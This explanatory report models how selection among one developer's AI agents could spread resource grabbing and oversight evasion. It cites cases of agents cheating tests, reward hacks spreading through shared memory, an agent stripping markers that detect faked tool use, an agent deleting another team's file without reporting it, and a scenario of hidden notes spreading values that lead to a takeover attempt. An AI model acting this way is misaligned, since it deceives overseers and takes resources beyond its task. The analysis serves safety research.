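# Selection among AI agents run by a single developer

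## The question and the ideas it rests on

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some members leave more copies than others. Biologists use the idea to explain how species change, but it also applies to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. A company can start thousands of agents from one model, give them different instructions and memories, keep the versions that do well and delete the rest. Several researchers have argued that such selection will favour agents that gather resources and escape human control, and that people will lose power to them. The best-known versions of the argument rely on rivalry between firms and between states, in which those that keep humans in charge lose out to those that do not. The question is how much of the argument still holds without that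 rivalry, when a single developer runs every agent.

Populations of the relevant size already exist. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 autonomous agents did the work under OpenAI's direction, using a model that the public cannot use. They explored different approaches, shared findings and built on whatever looked promising. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that this closely resembles evolution, because the system generates variants, keeps the good ones and passes useful information to later attempts.

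What spread in that search was ways of attacking a mathematical problem. Now suppose that a developer with no competitors applies the same method to the agents themselves. It has 10,000 of them at work on ordinary jobs. Each night it shuts down those with the poorest results and starts replacements from the prompts and stored notes of the best. A hundred agents, 1 per cent of the total, have fallen into a habit of requesting more computing power than their tasks call for. The extra power improves their results a little, so an agent with the habit leaves on average 10 per cent more copies than an agent without it. If $p_0$ is the share of agents with the habit at the start, $p_t$ the share after $t$ nights and $s$ the advantage in copying, then

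$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = (1+s)^t \, \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

With $s = 0.1$, the habit reaches about 54 per cent of the agents after fifty nights, even though nobody at the company chose it and no rival firm is involved. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every copy inherits the habit and that nobody notices. Both assumptions are open to doubt.

*Residual selection* is the selection that remains among one developer's agents once rival firms and states are gone. Two traits matter most. *Resource acquisition* means gaining compute, money, access or copies beyond what the assigned task requires. *Oversight evasion* is behaviour that stops the people in charge from seeing, recording or correcting misconduct.

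### Where rivalry enters the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose their influence by delegating to AI step by step, without any coordinated seizure of power. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, that need weakens, and so does the pressure to look after people.

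Competition would lead people to let this happen. Decision-makers will feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will eventually lose their place to those who do not. A company that insists on strict human oversight of its investments and supply chains will be slower than one that cedes control to AI, perhaps so much slower that it fails. A state that relies on humans for defence or economic planning will lose ground to states that do not. Kulveit and colleagues take the general rule from a study of competition between states by MacInnes and others, which says that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

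This is itself a selection argument, with organisations as the population. It works even if every manager and minister dislikes where things are heading, because organisations that hold back go out of business. Without rivals, that part of the argument fails, because a sole developer that keeps slow humans in charge of important decisions loses time and money but survives.

A developer without rivals may still delegate to AI. Kulveit and colleagues also list motives that don't depend on competition. AI administrators are cheaper and faster than human ones, and if the people at the top can control them, they don't take bribes or build their own power bases. But a developer without rivals can consider these advantages and still decide not to delegate, an option that a firm close to bankruptcy doesn't have.

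Competition also affects how much a developer can spend on safety. One commenter on the Alignment Forum's page for *Gradual Disempowerment* doubted that the failure the paper describes was plausible if developers could align each AI with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. The extra cost has to be small when competitors can skip it, but a developer without competitors can spend much more.

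Removing rivalry also removes a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues observe that communities whose practices badly harmed their own members tended to fail in competition with other communities, which roughly limited the harm. Competition should limit harm to companies in a similar way, since a company whose agents spent its resources on themselves would lose to a better-run competitor. A sole developer, however, can decay for a long time before anything replaces it. It therefore loses both a pressure to delegate and a penalty for delegating badly, and it is not obvious which loss is larger.

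*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper, holds that even the paths without power-seeking AI depend on the AI being misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people intended. If so, the no-rivals case needs a source of misalignment, which is another reason to look inside the population of agents. Residual selection is a candidate, since it could turn a mostly well-behaved population into a badly behaved one without any change in the developer's stated goals.

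### What selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the standard conditions in 1970. There are three:

1. **Variation.** The members of the population differ in some trait.
2. **Inheritance.** Copies tend to resemble whatever they came from.
3. **Differing rates of copying.** Members with the trait leave more copies, or fewer, than members without it, at least partly because of the trait.

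All three have to hold for the same trait. If the 10,000 agents are identical, the nightly cull has no differences to select among. If the habit of over-requesting compute disappears whenever an agent shuts down, copying the agents that have it doesn't spread the habit. And if those agents leave as many copies as the others, the habit's share stays the same, apart from chance changes. The number of copies a variant leaves, relative to other variants, is its *fitness*. This is separate from quality, so an excellent agent that the developer never copies has a fitness of zero.

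Selection occurs when a developer has a finite number of chips and uses them to run more copies of one variant than another. It does not require competition between firms or hostile competition between the agents.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues count among their forerunners, applied these conditions to AI in 2023, when agents like today's mostly did not exist yet. He argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one whose rule is "never break the law", so it will tend to get better results, and whoever wants results will copy it.

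In Hendrycks's account, corporations and militaries did the copying, each compelled to adopt the most effective agents because its competitors would. The second half of the argument depended mostly on this competition. Hendrycks also sketched the opposite case, a fictional laboratory so far ahead that its trustworthy researchers shape nearly all advanced AI, and presented it as an optimistic but highly improbable story. The question here is roughly whether that story is in fact optimistic.

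### Selection, luck and planning

Lewontin's conditions don't refer to what an agent wants. The rabies virus has no wants, yet it alters the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* uses the virus to show that an organism can manipulate a far more intelligent one. In the invented example, the habit of asking for too much compute would spread even if the agents that have it were simply bad at estimating what a task needs.

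Traits can also become common, or vanish, by luck. Biologists call this random drift, and it is strongest when carriers are few. Suppose that only one agent, not a hundred, has the habit, and that the number of copies it leaves each night varies at random around an average of 1.1 (a Poisson distribution). Its lineage, meaning the line of copies that descend from it, will die out about 82 per cent of the time despite the advantage. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, which discusses models of the self-copying molecules that may have preceded life, likewise describes how chance can eliminate a rare replicator whose growth rate is positive. With a hundred carriers at the start, the probability that every line dies out is negligible. A developer that launches thousands of instances (running copies) from one new prompt therefore makes it much less likely that chance will eliminate the prompt's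 traits early on.

Repeating the process helps distinguish selection from drift, because selection pushes a trait in the same direction in most runs, while drift can move it in different directions from run to run.

Planning is different from both. An agent could reason its way to wanting more power and act on that conclusion in one afternoon, without any copying. And if every instance of a model grabs compute because training inclined all of them to, selection among them cannot be the explanation, because they do not vary in that behaviour. An incident in which an agent took resources it should not have taken shows that the behaviour exists. To show selection, one would also need to find that agents with the behaviour left more copies because of it. Planning and selection can occur together, since an agent that planned to have itself copied would be very fit if it succeeded.

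### Breeders and ecosystems

Hendrycks chose not to distinguish artificial selection, in which people choose what to copy, from natural selection. He saw little use in the distinction because the people choosing are mostly responding to competitive pressure. That reason no longer applies when there is a single developer and no competition, and it then matters a great deal who decides what to copy and by what standard.

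This report takes its terms from *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. In their *breeder* scenarios, humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. In *ecosystem* scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, human control erodes, and whatever copies itself best spreads. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

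Programmers have built evolving systems both with and without an explicit selection step. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the usual method of evolutionary computation as a loop that generates a population, scores each member against a set objective, selects on the scores, varies the survivors, and repeats. The population stays the same size, and each new generation begins only after the programmer's selection step has run. Self-replicating programs have no such step, and their numbers rise and fall with births and deaths. The earliest example is Darwin, a 1961 Bell Labs game between programs written to stop one another from running.

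In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry used the distinction to argue that evolving by some form of selection does not by itself make AIs selfish or dangerous. He argued that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

A sole developer starts out as a breeder, and this can go badly in two ways. The developer's selection standard can reward a trait that nobody wanted, as with the nightly cull above. Or the developer can lose control of the copying, and the population then becomes an ecosystem, even though it still runs on one company's computers. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) think both are real dangers, while Boudry thinks they overstate how close the danger is.

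The two scenarios are less distinct than their names suggest. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system that Lo and Zhao discuss, agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. People set up the process, but AI does nearly everything inside it. Subagents, which are instances that another instance starts and directs, also fall between the two scenarios. A human gave permission for subagents in general, but an AI decided to start a particular one forty times from the same prompt. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but think it will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Until then, a workable test is to ask who decided on each act of copying, and by what standard.

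### What "one developer" assumes

A single developer here means one organisation that controls all the hardware on which AI agents run. It is responsible for every instance, every subagent and every automated firm (a business unit in which AI agents do both the work and the management). No other company or state has agents of comparable ability, customers have no other supplier, and at the outset no copy of the model runs on outside machines. The assumption of a single developer would no longer hold if a copy escaped and set itself up elsewhere.

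A single developer may still have staff who disagree and departments that compete for budget. It may or may not be well-meaning. It does not see everything its agents do, and sharing an owner does not guarantee that the agents will cooperate. Its compute is still limited, even without rivals.

The assumption also raises a political concern. *AI Centralization and the One Ring* argues that a single dominant AI project would, whatever its intentions, be "deeply and perhaps abruptly disempowering to the rest of the world." That may well be right, but it concerns most people losing power to a few people. The question here is whether humans, including those who run the developer, would lose power to AI agents. Someone who thinks concentration of power is the worse danger could still want an answer to this question.

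No developer without competitors exists, but assuming one is useful because each real company already runs large numbers of agents under one owner. If residual selection occurs inside such a company, a treaty or merger that ended the race between companies would not end it. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret because their managers consider competitors when they choose which agents to keep. For each choice, one has to ask whether a manager without competitors would have made it too.

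The case depends on seven questions. If the answer to either of the first two is "no" for resource acquisition or oversight evasion, residual selection does not favour that trait, and the other five questions hardly matter.

1. What exactly does the developer copy, in what respects do the copies differ, and which of those differences do later copies inherit?
2. Do the developer's own choices about what to keep reward resource acquisition or oversight evasion?
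3. Do its checks and penalties remove the offenders, or only the offenders that are easy to catch?
4. Does the record of a real developer's agents show selection, or misbehaviour with some other cause?
5. Do automated firms and internal markets under one owner bring back the rivalry that the assumption took out?
6. Which measures would stop or weaken the selection, and at what cost?
7. If the selection goes on regardless, do humans actually lose power, or does the developer merely end up with wasteful and dishonest software?

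## Finding what is copied, what varies and what is inherited

A sceptic could object that the nightly cull in the invented example changes nothing that later agents could inherit, because all 10,000 agents run on the same model. A model is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input, and every instance has exactly the same weights. Similarly, if someone threw away every coin that landed tails and minted replacements from the ones that landed heads, the new coins would still land heads half the time.

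The objection is correct about weights. Whether it is correct about agents depends on what else carries over from one agent to the next, and how reliably. The earlier calculation assumed that every copy inherits the habit of requesting too much compute. Suppose instead that fresh copies replace the whole population each night, that a copy of an agent with the habit has it with probability $h$, and that other agents never acquire it. Then

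$$p_{t+1} = \frac{h(1+s)\,p_t}{1+s\,p_t}$$

While the habit is rare, its share grows only if $h(1+s) > 1$, so a habit with a small copying advantage has to be copied very faithfully to spread. With an advantage of 10 per cent, $h$ has to be above about 0.91. If $h$ is 0.95, the habit spreads until 45 per cent of the agents have it. If $h$ is 0.90, it slowly dies out, even though the agents that have it keep leaving more copies than the others.

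### What a developer can copy

An agent includes a *harness* as well as the model's weights. The harness is the software that determines what information the model receives, what past experience it can look up and how it can act. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes agents that keep learning only through changes to the harness, while the model stays frozen. The table lists five things that a developer or its agents could copy, with rough estimates of their turnover times.

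| Unit | What makes copies | Where variation comes from | How faithfully it passes on | Turnover | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions and training checkpoints (saved states of the weights) | Servers load the weights into each new instance; later versions may build on earlier ones | Training data, rewards, chance | Exactly between instances, partly between versions | Hours for checkpoints, months for versions | Mostly senior staff |
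| Fine-tuned adapters (small sets of extra weights) | Staff or software reuse or merge the files | Further training on special data; merging | Exactly when reused, unpredictably when merged | Days to weeks | Departments or automated pipelines |
| Prompts and stored memories | The harness loads the text into new instances | Edits by staff and by agents | The text exactly, the resulting behaviour less so | Minutes to days | Staff for main prompts, often agents for memories |
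| Messages and tools passed between instances | Other instances read, reuse or rewrite them | Rewording and modification | Loosely for messages, exactly for unmodified tools | Seconds to hours | Mostly agents |
| Whole business units | Managers set up new units from a successful template | Different instructions, tools and mixes of agents | Well if managers copy the full configuration | Weeks to years | Top management |

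People have the most control over the weights and the least over messages, which are also replaced fastest. On a shared message board like the one OpenAI's agents had in summer 2026, a hundred agents can act on a post before any employee has read it.

Adapters, unlike most of the other units, can be merged. Rana and Singh take up a suggestion from *Evolvable AI* to treat adapters, fine-tuned models and merged models as genetic material. Merging mixes traits from two parents, roughly as sexual reproduction does. A department that merges in an adapter for its skill at writing contracts also gets whatever else that adapter learned.

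Business units belong on the list even though a department doesn't reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside structures and cultural practices can impose heritable differences in fitness on larger groupings. A developer does this if it closes its weakest automated firms every quarter and clones the strongest. Because the staff are files that can be copied, such clones could be much more exact than a new branch of a human company.

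### Differences between model versions

All instances of one version have the same weights, but developers usually run several versions at once. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

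Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were much closer together, at 0.8 and 1.1 per cent.

The identical-copies objection fails here because every instance of Flash inherits Flash's tendencies in full. If a developer had 10,000 agents on Neon and moved half of them to Flash to save money, the expected cheating rate on these tests would rise from 8.0 to 35.4 per cent, although neither model had changed. Müller and colleagues add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Every instance of a model would share any flaw that the tests missed.

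Other tests show smaller gaps. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, which ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12.6 per cent. Chance alone could produce differences this small. Later versions may have inherited the tendency, or OpenAI may simply have kept using similar training methods. CyberScoop reports that the institute's researchers suspect that training and alignment techniques are responsible, and that they found no relation between a model's capability and its propensity to cheat. If they are right, the developer has a lot of control over this source of variation.

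### Reinforcement learning as selection within one model

Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In an idealised version, if $\pi(a)$ and $\pi(b)$ are the probabilities of two behaviours, $r_a$ and $r_b$ their scores and $\eta$ the size of the adjustment, one round of training gives

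$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(b)} = e^{\eta (r_a - r_b)} \, \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}$$

The equation has the same form as the one for the spread of the compute habit, with $e^{\eta(r_a-r_b)}$ in place of $1+s$. A rare behaviour can become the model's normal behaviour if the grader happens to reward it. Training can't directly reinforce a behaviour that the model never produces, just as natural selection can't spread a trait that no member of the population has.

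The likeness to Darwinian selection is limited, though. Behaviours inside a model have no offspring and no separate lines of descent. They also share weights, so reinforcing one can change others that the grader never scored, whereas one animal's traits do not alter those of its neighbours. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, but the training program calculates which changes to the weights should raise the score.

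Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that reinforcement learning is also a poor way for one instance to pass a particular idea to later ones. When training relies on human feedback, people decide how strongly to reinforce each behaviour. An instance would already have to be gaming its training to use it to store ideas for later instances. Training is better seen as a source of new variants. Selection in the full sense occurs when the developer picks one checkpoint over another and starts thousands of instances from it.

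### Testing the identical-copies objection

The objection holds for instances that keep no memory. They behave differently from one another because a model picks its words partly at random, but the differences disappear when the task ends. If one instance happens to request too much compute and gets a good result, the next is no more likely to do the same, because it starts from the same weights and prompt.

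The objection fails if instances can read what other instances left behind. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed. They could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break their instructions by writing code designed to get past the test.

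Seven per cent of agents based on gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of each member's earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Every agent in this comparison had the same weights, so the difference in behaviour came from what they saw in the record.

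Later agents easily inherited a way around one particular test, but hardly any general willingness to cheat. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on, in the same conversation, to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so the gap fell from 38 percentage points to 7.

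A trait that copies so poorly should die out unless its advantage is very large, according to the formula at the start of this section, but that formula covers only transmission from an agent to its own copies. A shared record also lets a trick pass between agents that are running at the same time, as bacteria pass genes to their neighbours. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six others, and planted one cheat in each network. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three further rounds. The cheat multiplied although no agent had left more copies than any other, so in this case it makes sense to treat the piece of code as the thing under selection and the agents as its environment.

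Official approval helped a cheat to spread, but adding a note that an audit had reversed the approval cut copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. A developer that leaves rejected work where other agents can read it gives up some control over copying.

The choice of model still matters a great deal. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which they saw an accepted cheat, so identical weights can make a whole population resistant as well as vulnerable. It is unclear how far the results extend, because the experiments covered only programming problems and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Beating a faulty test also differs from acquiring resources or hiding from overseers.

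### How misaligned values could spread

Instances might also pass on goals, which is more worrying. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, imagines a model that in some contexts dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually this has no effect, but occasionally an instance leaves a note in a long-term memory that humans can't read, to make later instances care more about the issue. After many such notes, the concern could grow strong enough to motivate an attempt to take power over the company.

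The general argument is that some values help spread themselves. An instance with the goal of long-term influence has a reason to pass that goal on to other instances, while an instance whose only goal is to finish its current task does not. Tests before deployment could easily miss this tendency, because it is rare at the start and no tester can reproduce months of accumulated notes.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from May 2026, extends the account to models without a dedicated memory. Tendencies could spread through shared codebases, or an instance could start an unauthorised deployment, break into other systems from there, and alter the prompts and memory files of other instances. The article's example of an odd trait spreading through text on the internet is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" on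 the social network X.

Redwood Research at first called this risk speculative and knew of no clear examples. By May 2026 it considered the risk the most plausible near-term route to AI that consistently works against its developer. It still thought this quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were bad at stealth, reliability and long-term planning. It also argued that misalignment can in some ways spread more easily in deployment than in training.

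There is good reason to expect selection among written memories to be weaker and more benign than training. Reinforcement learning scores enormous numbers of attempts and changes the weights directly. A note can only work through weights that stay fixed, and if training has produced a model that doesn't scheme, few notes will make it scheme. Notes that help today also get copied more times than notes whose benefits arrive in six months, which should favour sloppy work and cheating over long-term plots. However, an agent that stays on a project for months has a reason to protect its work from future changes, which it would not have during a short training task. The argument also becomes less reliable if developers replace written notes with numerical memories that people cannot read. Among written notes, tricks like those in Vaid's experiments seem likely to spread well before ambitions do.

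Rare events become likely when a model runs often enough. *Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale*, a forum post, imagines a model that misbehaves once in 100,000 outputs. In one of every 100,000 of those cases, the model reads the bad output back and produces more like it. At ten billion runs a day, about one such loop would start each day. A commenter replied that the loops would use up the company's compute budget and then stop. Another answered that a loop that also did some useful work might go unnoticed for a long time, much as HIV leaves its hosts alive for years. A single developer's budget does limit runaway copying, but its staff have to notice where the compute is going.

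### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some systems make inheritance between agents part of the design. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one coding agent that ran on a frozen model. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent studied its own test results, proposed an improvement and rewrote its code to include it. The system added the child to the archive if it ran and could still edit code, and otherwise discarded it. The best agents' success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent.

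All three of Lewontin's conditions hold here even though the weights never changed during the experiment. Agents inherit code, which is copied exactly except where an agent edits it. Lo and Zhao recount one edit that bears directly on oversight, in which a descendant agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect when an agent had only pretended to use a tool. Because that change was in the code, a child of that agent would inherit it.

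Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change the rules for choosing parents, so humans still controlled selection. Some later designs give agents more control. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of how productive whole lineages are. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

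Karten's *Continual Harness* describes software that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills, deploy subagents and refine its own prompt as it works, without resets or separate generations. In tests on the video games Pokémon Red and Emerald, the software started with no memories or ready-made tools. *Prime Agent* (2026) uses the same approach. Each stored entry normally belongs to one session, but on explicit request it can become global and remain available to later sessions, so only global entries can form a lineage. The system also records where each change came from and can undo changes, and the agents can't alter the base prompt.

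### How fast a population can change

Lo and Zhao compare three ways a population can adapt after its circumstances change. At the start, one member in 10,000 already has the best behaviour for the new conditions. In *Darwinian* adaptation, behaviour is fixed, and the population improves only because the better-adapted lineage outgrows the other. *Lamarckian* adaptation is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms pass on improvements acquired during life. Here the badly adapted lineage closes 10 per cent of its remaining gap to the best behaviour in each generation and passes on what it learned. In *agent-directed* adaptation, that lineage also generates variants of its own behaviour, and an evaluator keeps the best.

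In the simulations, eliminating 99 per cent of the lost growth took about 145 generations by the Darwinian route, 22 by the Lamarckian and 6.2 by the agent-directed route with one variant per generation. Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the better lineage starts out rare. It gains about 0.081 in log growth per generation, so it needs roughly $\ln(10{,}000)/0.081 \approx 114$ generations to become as common as the other. The ranking of the first two routes is less secure than these figures suggest, because the Lamarckian route stays ahead in the long run only if learning closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation, and the simulations used only 10 per cent.

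Agents that share a written memory are closer to the Lamarckian case, while those in the Darwin Gödel Machine are closer to the agent-directed one. A bad habit in such a population could spread much faster than biological examples suggest. But learning also makes lineages more alike, which weakens selection between them. Some rapid changes in a developer's agents will happen because the agents learned the same thing, with little selection involved.

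Lo and Zhao also gave the evaluator a wrong target. The agents still improved quickly by the evaluator's standard, and generating more variants only made them reach the wrong behaviour sooner. The population eventually recovered because members with the right behaviour continued to leave more offspring in the real environment. A sole developer can't count on this recovery, because it decides which agents to copy. If it uses the same faulty measure to decide, nothing in the model corrects the error.

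### Two deployments of 10,000 agents

Rana and Singh propose checking AI deployments for five properties: agents or their software can create new instances; prompts, memories, tools or code persist and are passed on; something produces variation; something rewards some variants over others; and the agents can use outside systems such as browsers, cloud resources or company workflows. They want release decisions to depend on measurable thresholds.

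Imagine two deployments of 10,000 agents on the same model. In both, agents can start subagents and use a browser, and the developer scores their work every night. In the first, each agent begins with the same human-written prompt, does one task and leaves no notes. In the second, all the agents read from and write to a shared permanent memory.

The first deployment clearly has three of the five properties: instance creation, rewards and access. It has variation only in the weak sense that agents behave somewhat differently by chance, and it has no inheritance. The agents therefore have no lasting differences for the nightly scores to act on, so the identical-copies objection succeeds.

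A developer can easily lose this result by accident, however. If the agents work on a shared codebase, their comments and scripts in effect serve as a memory. If employees revise the prompt according to the nightly scores, its successive versions form a lineage bred by humans. And if the developer trains its next model on the agents' records, as *Prime Agent* suggests, that model can inherit successful behaviour through its weights months later.

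The second deployment has all five properties. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a similar working system, in which agents running on a frozen model search a shared memory, save lessons for "future agents" and report which retrieved lessons were relevant. If these reports affect which lessons the memory returns next, the agents do part of the selecting.

Suppose one of the 10,000 agents writes a truthful note that jobs fail less often when agents request twice the recommended compute. Any agent can find the note and many will find it useful, so the habit no longer depends on which agents survive the night. Resource acquisition can therefore be heritable in this population. Oversight evasion can be too, for instance if an agent writes that reviewers never open log files above a certain size. Vaid's results suggest that specific instructions like these will pass between agents much more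 reliably than a general desire to acquire compute or to hide.

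## Working out which traits the developer's choices reward

When a single developer runs the agents, whether a heritable habit gets an agent copied more often depends mainly on what the developer rewards, which can differ a good deal from what the developer wants. Predicting whether over-requesting compute or hiding misconduct will spread requires tracing how each habit affects the decisions about which agents to copy.

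### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that does the bookkeeping for any trait in any population. Let $z$ be an agent's value for the trait, such as the share of its jobs in which it breaks a rule, and let $w$ be the number of copies it leaves in the next round. The average value of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

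A bar and E both denote population averages, and $\Delta z$ is how much an agent's copies differ from it in the trait. The change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with fitness plus a term for imperfect inheritance, each divided by mean fitness. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so the first term is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies.

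The equation follows from the definitions of its terms and predicts nothing by itself. It is useful because it separates selection (the first term) from everything that changes a trait between an agent and its copies (the second). A developer is unusually well placed to tell them apart because it can log all copying and compute both terms from its own records.

### A rule-breaker that scores better

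Suppose the developer requires a safety check before each job ends, and 1 per cent of its agents skip it. Skipping saves time, so these agents score better, and the developer copies them 5 per cent more per round than the rest. Each rule-breaker has a $z$ of 1 and every other agent has a $z$ of 0, so the average of $z$ is the share of rule-breakers. If copying is faithful, the second term is zero. The covariance is $0.05 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.000495$ and mean fitness is 1.0005, so the share rises from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent in the first round.

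Even a small advantage, such as 5 per cent a round, compounds. If the ratio of rule-breakers to others starts at 1 to 99 and grows at that rate, rule-breakers make up half the population when $1.05^t = 99$, after about 94 rounds. With a 20 per cent advantage, it takes about 25 rounds. If the developer copies its agents every night, that is about three months with the smaller advantage and under four weeks with the larger. If it copies them every hour, it is about four days with the smaller advantage and about one day with the larger.

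The spread is slow at first because a rare trait adds little variation for the developer's choices to act on. With the 5 per cent advantage, the rule-breakers take 49 rounds to reach a tenth of the population but only 45 more to reach half. Someone who waits for the average to look alarming has used up much of the time available.

Stopping the spread takes less than one might expect. If the developer removes a fraction $r$ of the rule-breakers in each round before it copies the rest, the advantage $s$ disappears when

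$$(1+s)(1-r) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

If rule-breakers have a 5 per cent advantage, removing just under 5 per cent of them per round keeps their share steady. For a 20 per cent advantage, the figure is about 17 per cent. At a removal rate of 10 per cent, rule-breakers with the 5 per cent advantage become half as common about every twelve rounds. If reviewers also mistakenly remove 2 per cent of the honest agents, they have to catch 6.7 per cent of these rule-breakers to keep the share steady. The calculation assumes that all rule-breakers are equally easy to catch, which is unlikely to stay true for long.

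The second term of the Price equation is negative when copies lose a habit, which can make a habit with a small advantage die out. The term is positive when copies gain a habit that the original agents lacked. If 0.2 per cent of the honest agents' copies learn the trick from a note in a shared memory, the share of rule-breakers rises by about 0.2 percentage points in the first round, four times the rise due to the preference for higher scores. While a habit is rare, shared records may do more to spread it than the developer's choice of agents does.

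The habit can spread even if it doesn't improve the score. If the prompt that produces the best contract-writing agents also tells them to skip the check, a developer that copies those agents will spread the skipping too. Biologists call this hitchhiking. A hitchhiking habit is easier to fix than one that raises the score, because the developer can delete the instruction without making the agents score worse.

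### When gathering resources leads to more copies

An agent that obtains more compute does not automatically leave more copies, whereas an animal that finds more food can usually raise more young. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that humans will, at least initially, decide which AI systems receive computing resources and so which lineages grow. In that theory, humans control the fitness function, but the programs determine what their descendants are like. Most of the developer's influence is therefore on the first term of the Price equation (selection), while much of the agents' influence is on the second (transmission).

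Agents that get more resources can still end up being copied more, in several ways. The simplest is that extra compute improves an agent's results and the developer copies whatever gets good results, as in the invented example of the nightly cull. The problem is worse when agents share a pool of compute. If ten agents share 100 units equally, and each agent's output is the square root of the compute it uses, each produces 3.16 and the total is 31.6. If one agent instead takes 19 units and leaves the other nine with 9 each, it produces 4.36 and each of the others produces 3.00. Its score is 45 per cent higher than theirs, but total output falls to 31.4. A developer that copies the top scorer would therefore copy the agent that reduced the developer's total output.

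Poultry breeders ran into a similar problem. They fully controlled which hens reproduced, but they chose hens by individual egg production, and in a crowded cage the hen that lays the most eggs may be one that bullies its cagemates. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir selected hens by the performance of whole cages instead, and within a few generations egg production rose and deaths fell sharply.

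The developer can also change how it scores agents. If it divides output by compute used, the greedy agent gets 0.23 against 0.33 for the others and comes last. But division also rewards agents for attempting as little as possible. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each unit of compute avoids this. If the penalty is 0.158, roughly the output that one more unit adds when shares are equal, an agent that takes 19 units scores below the others, and using 10 units gives the highest score.

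Budgeting can also reward agents that use more compute. Many human organisations base a department's budget for next year on what it spent this year, so departments spend everything they have. If a developer allots compute this way, departments of agents that use more compute are allotted more later, and if the agents can use their allocation to run more instances, heavier use also leads to more copies of them.

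The connection is most direct when agents start subagents. If an agent obtains a budget for twelve subagents and others get ten, it has a 20 per cent advantage, enough to take its lineage from 1 per cent to half of the population in 25 rounds. The lineage grows this way only if the subagents inherit the habit of obtaining a larger budget and start subagents of their own.

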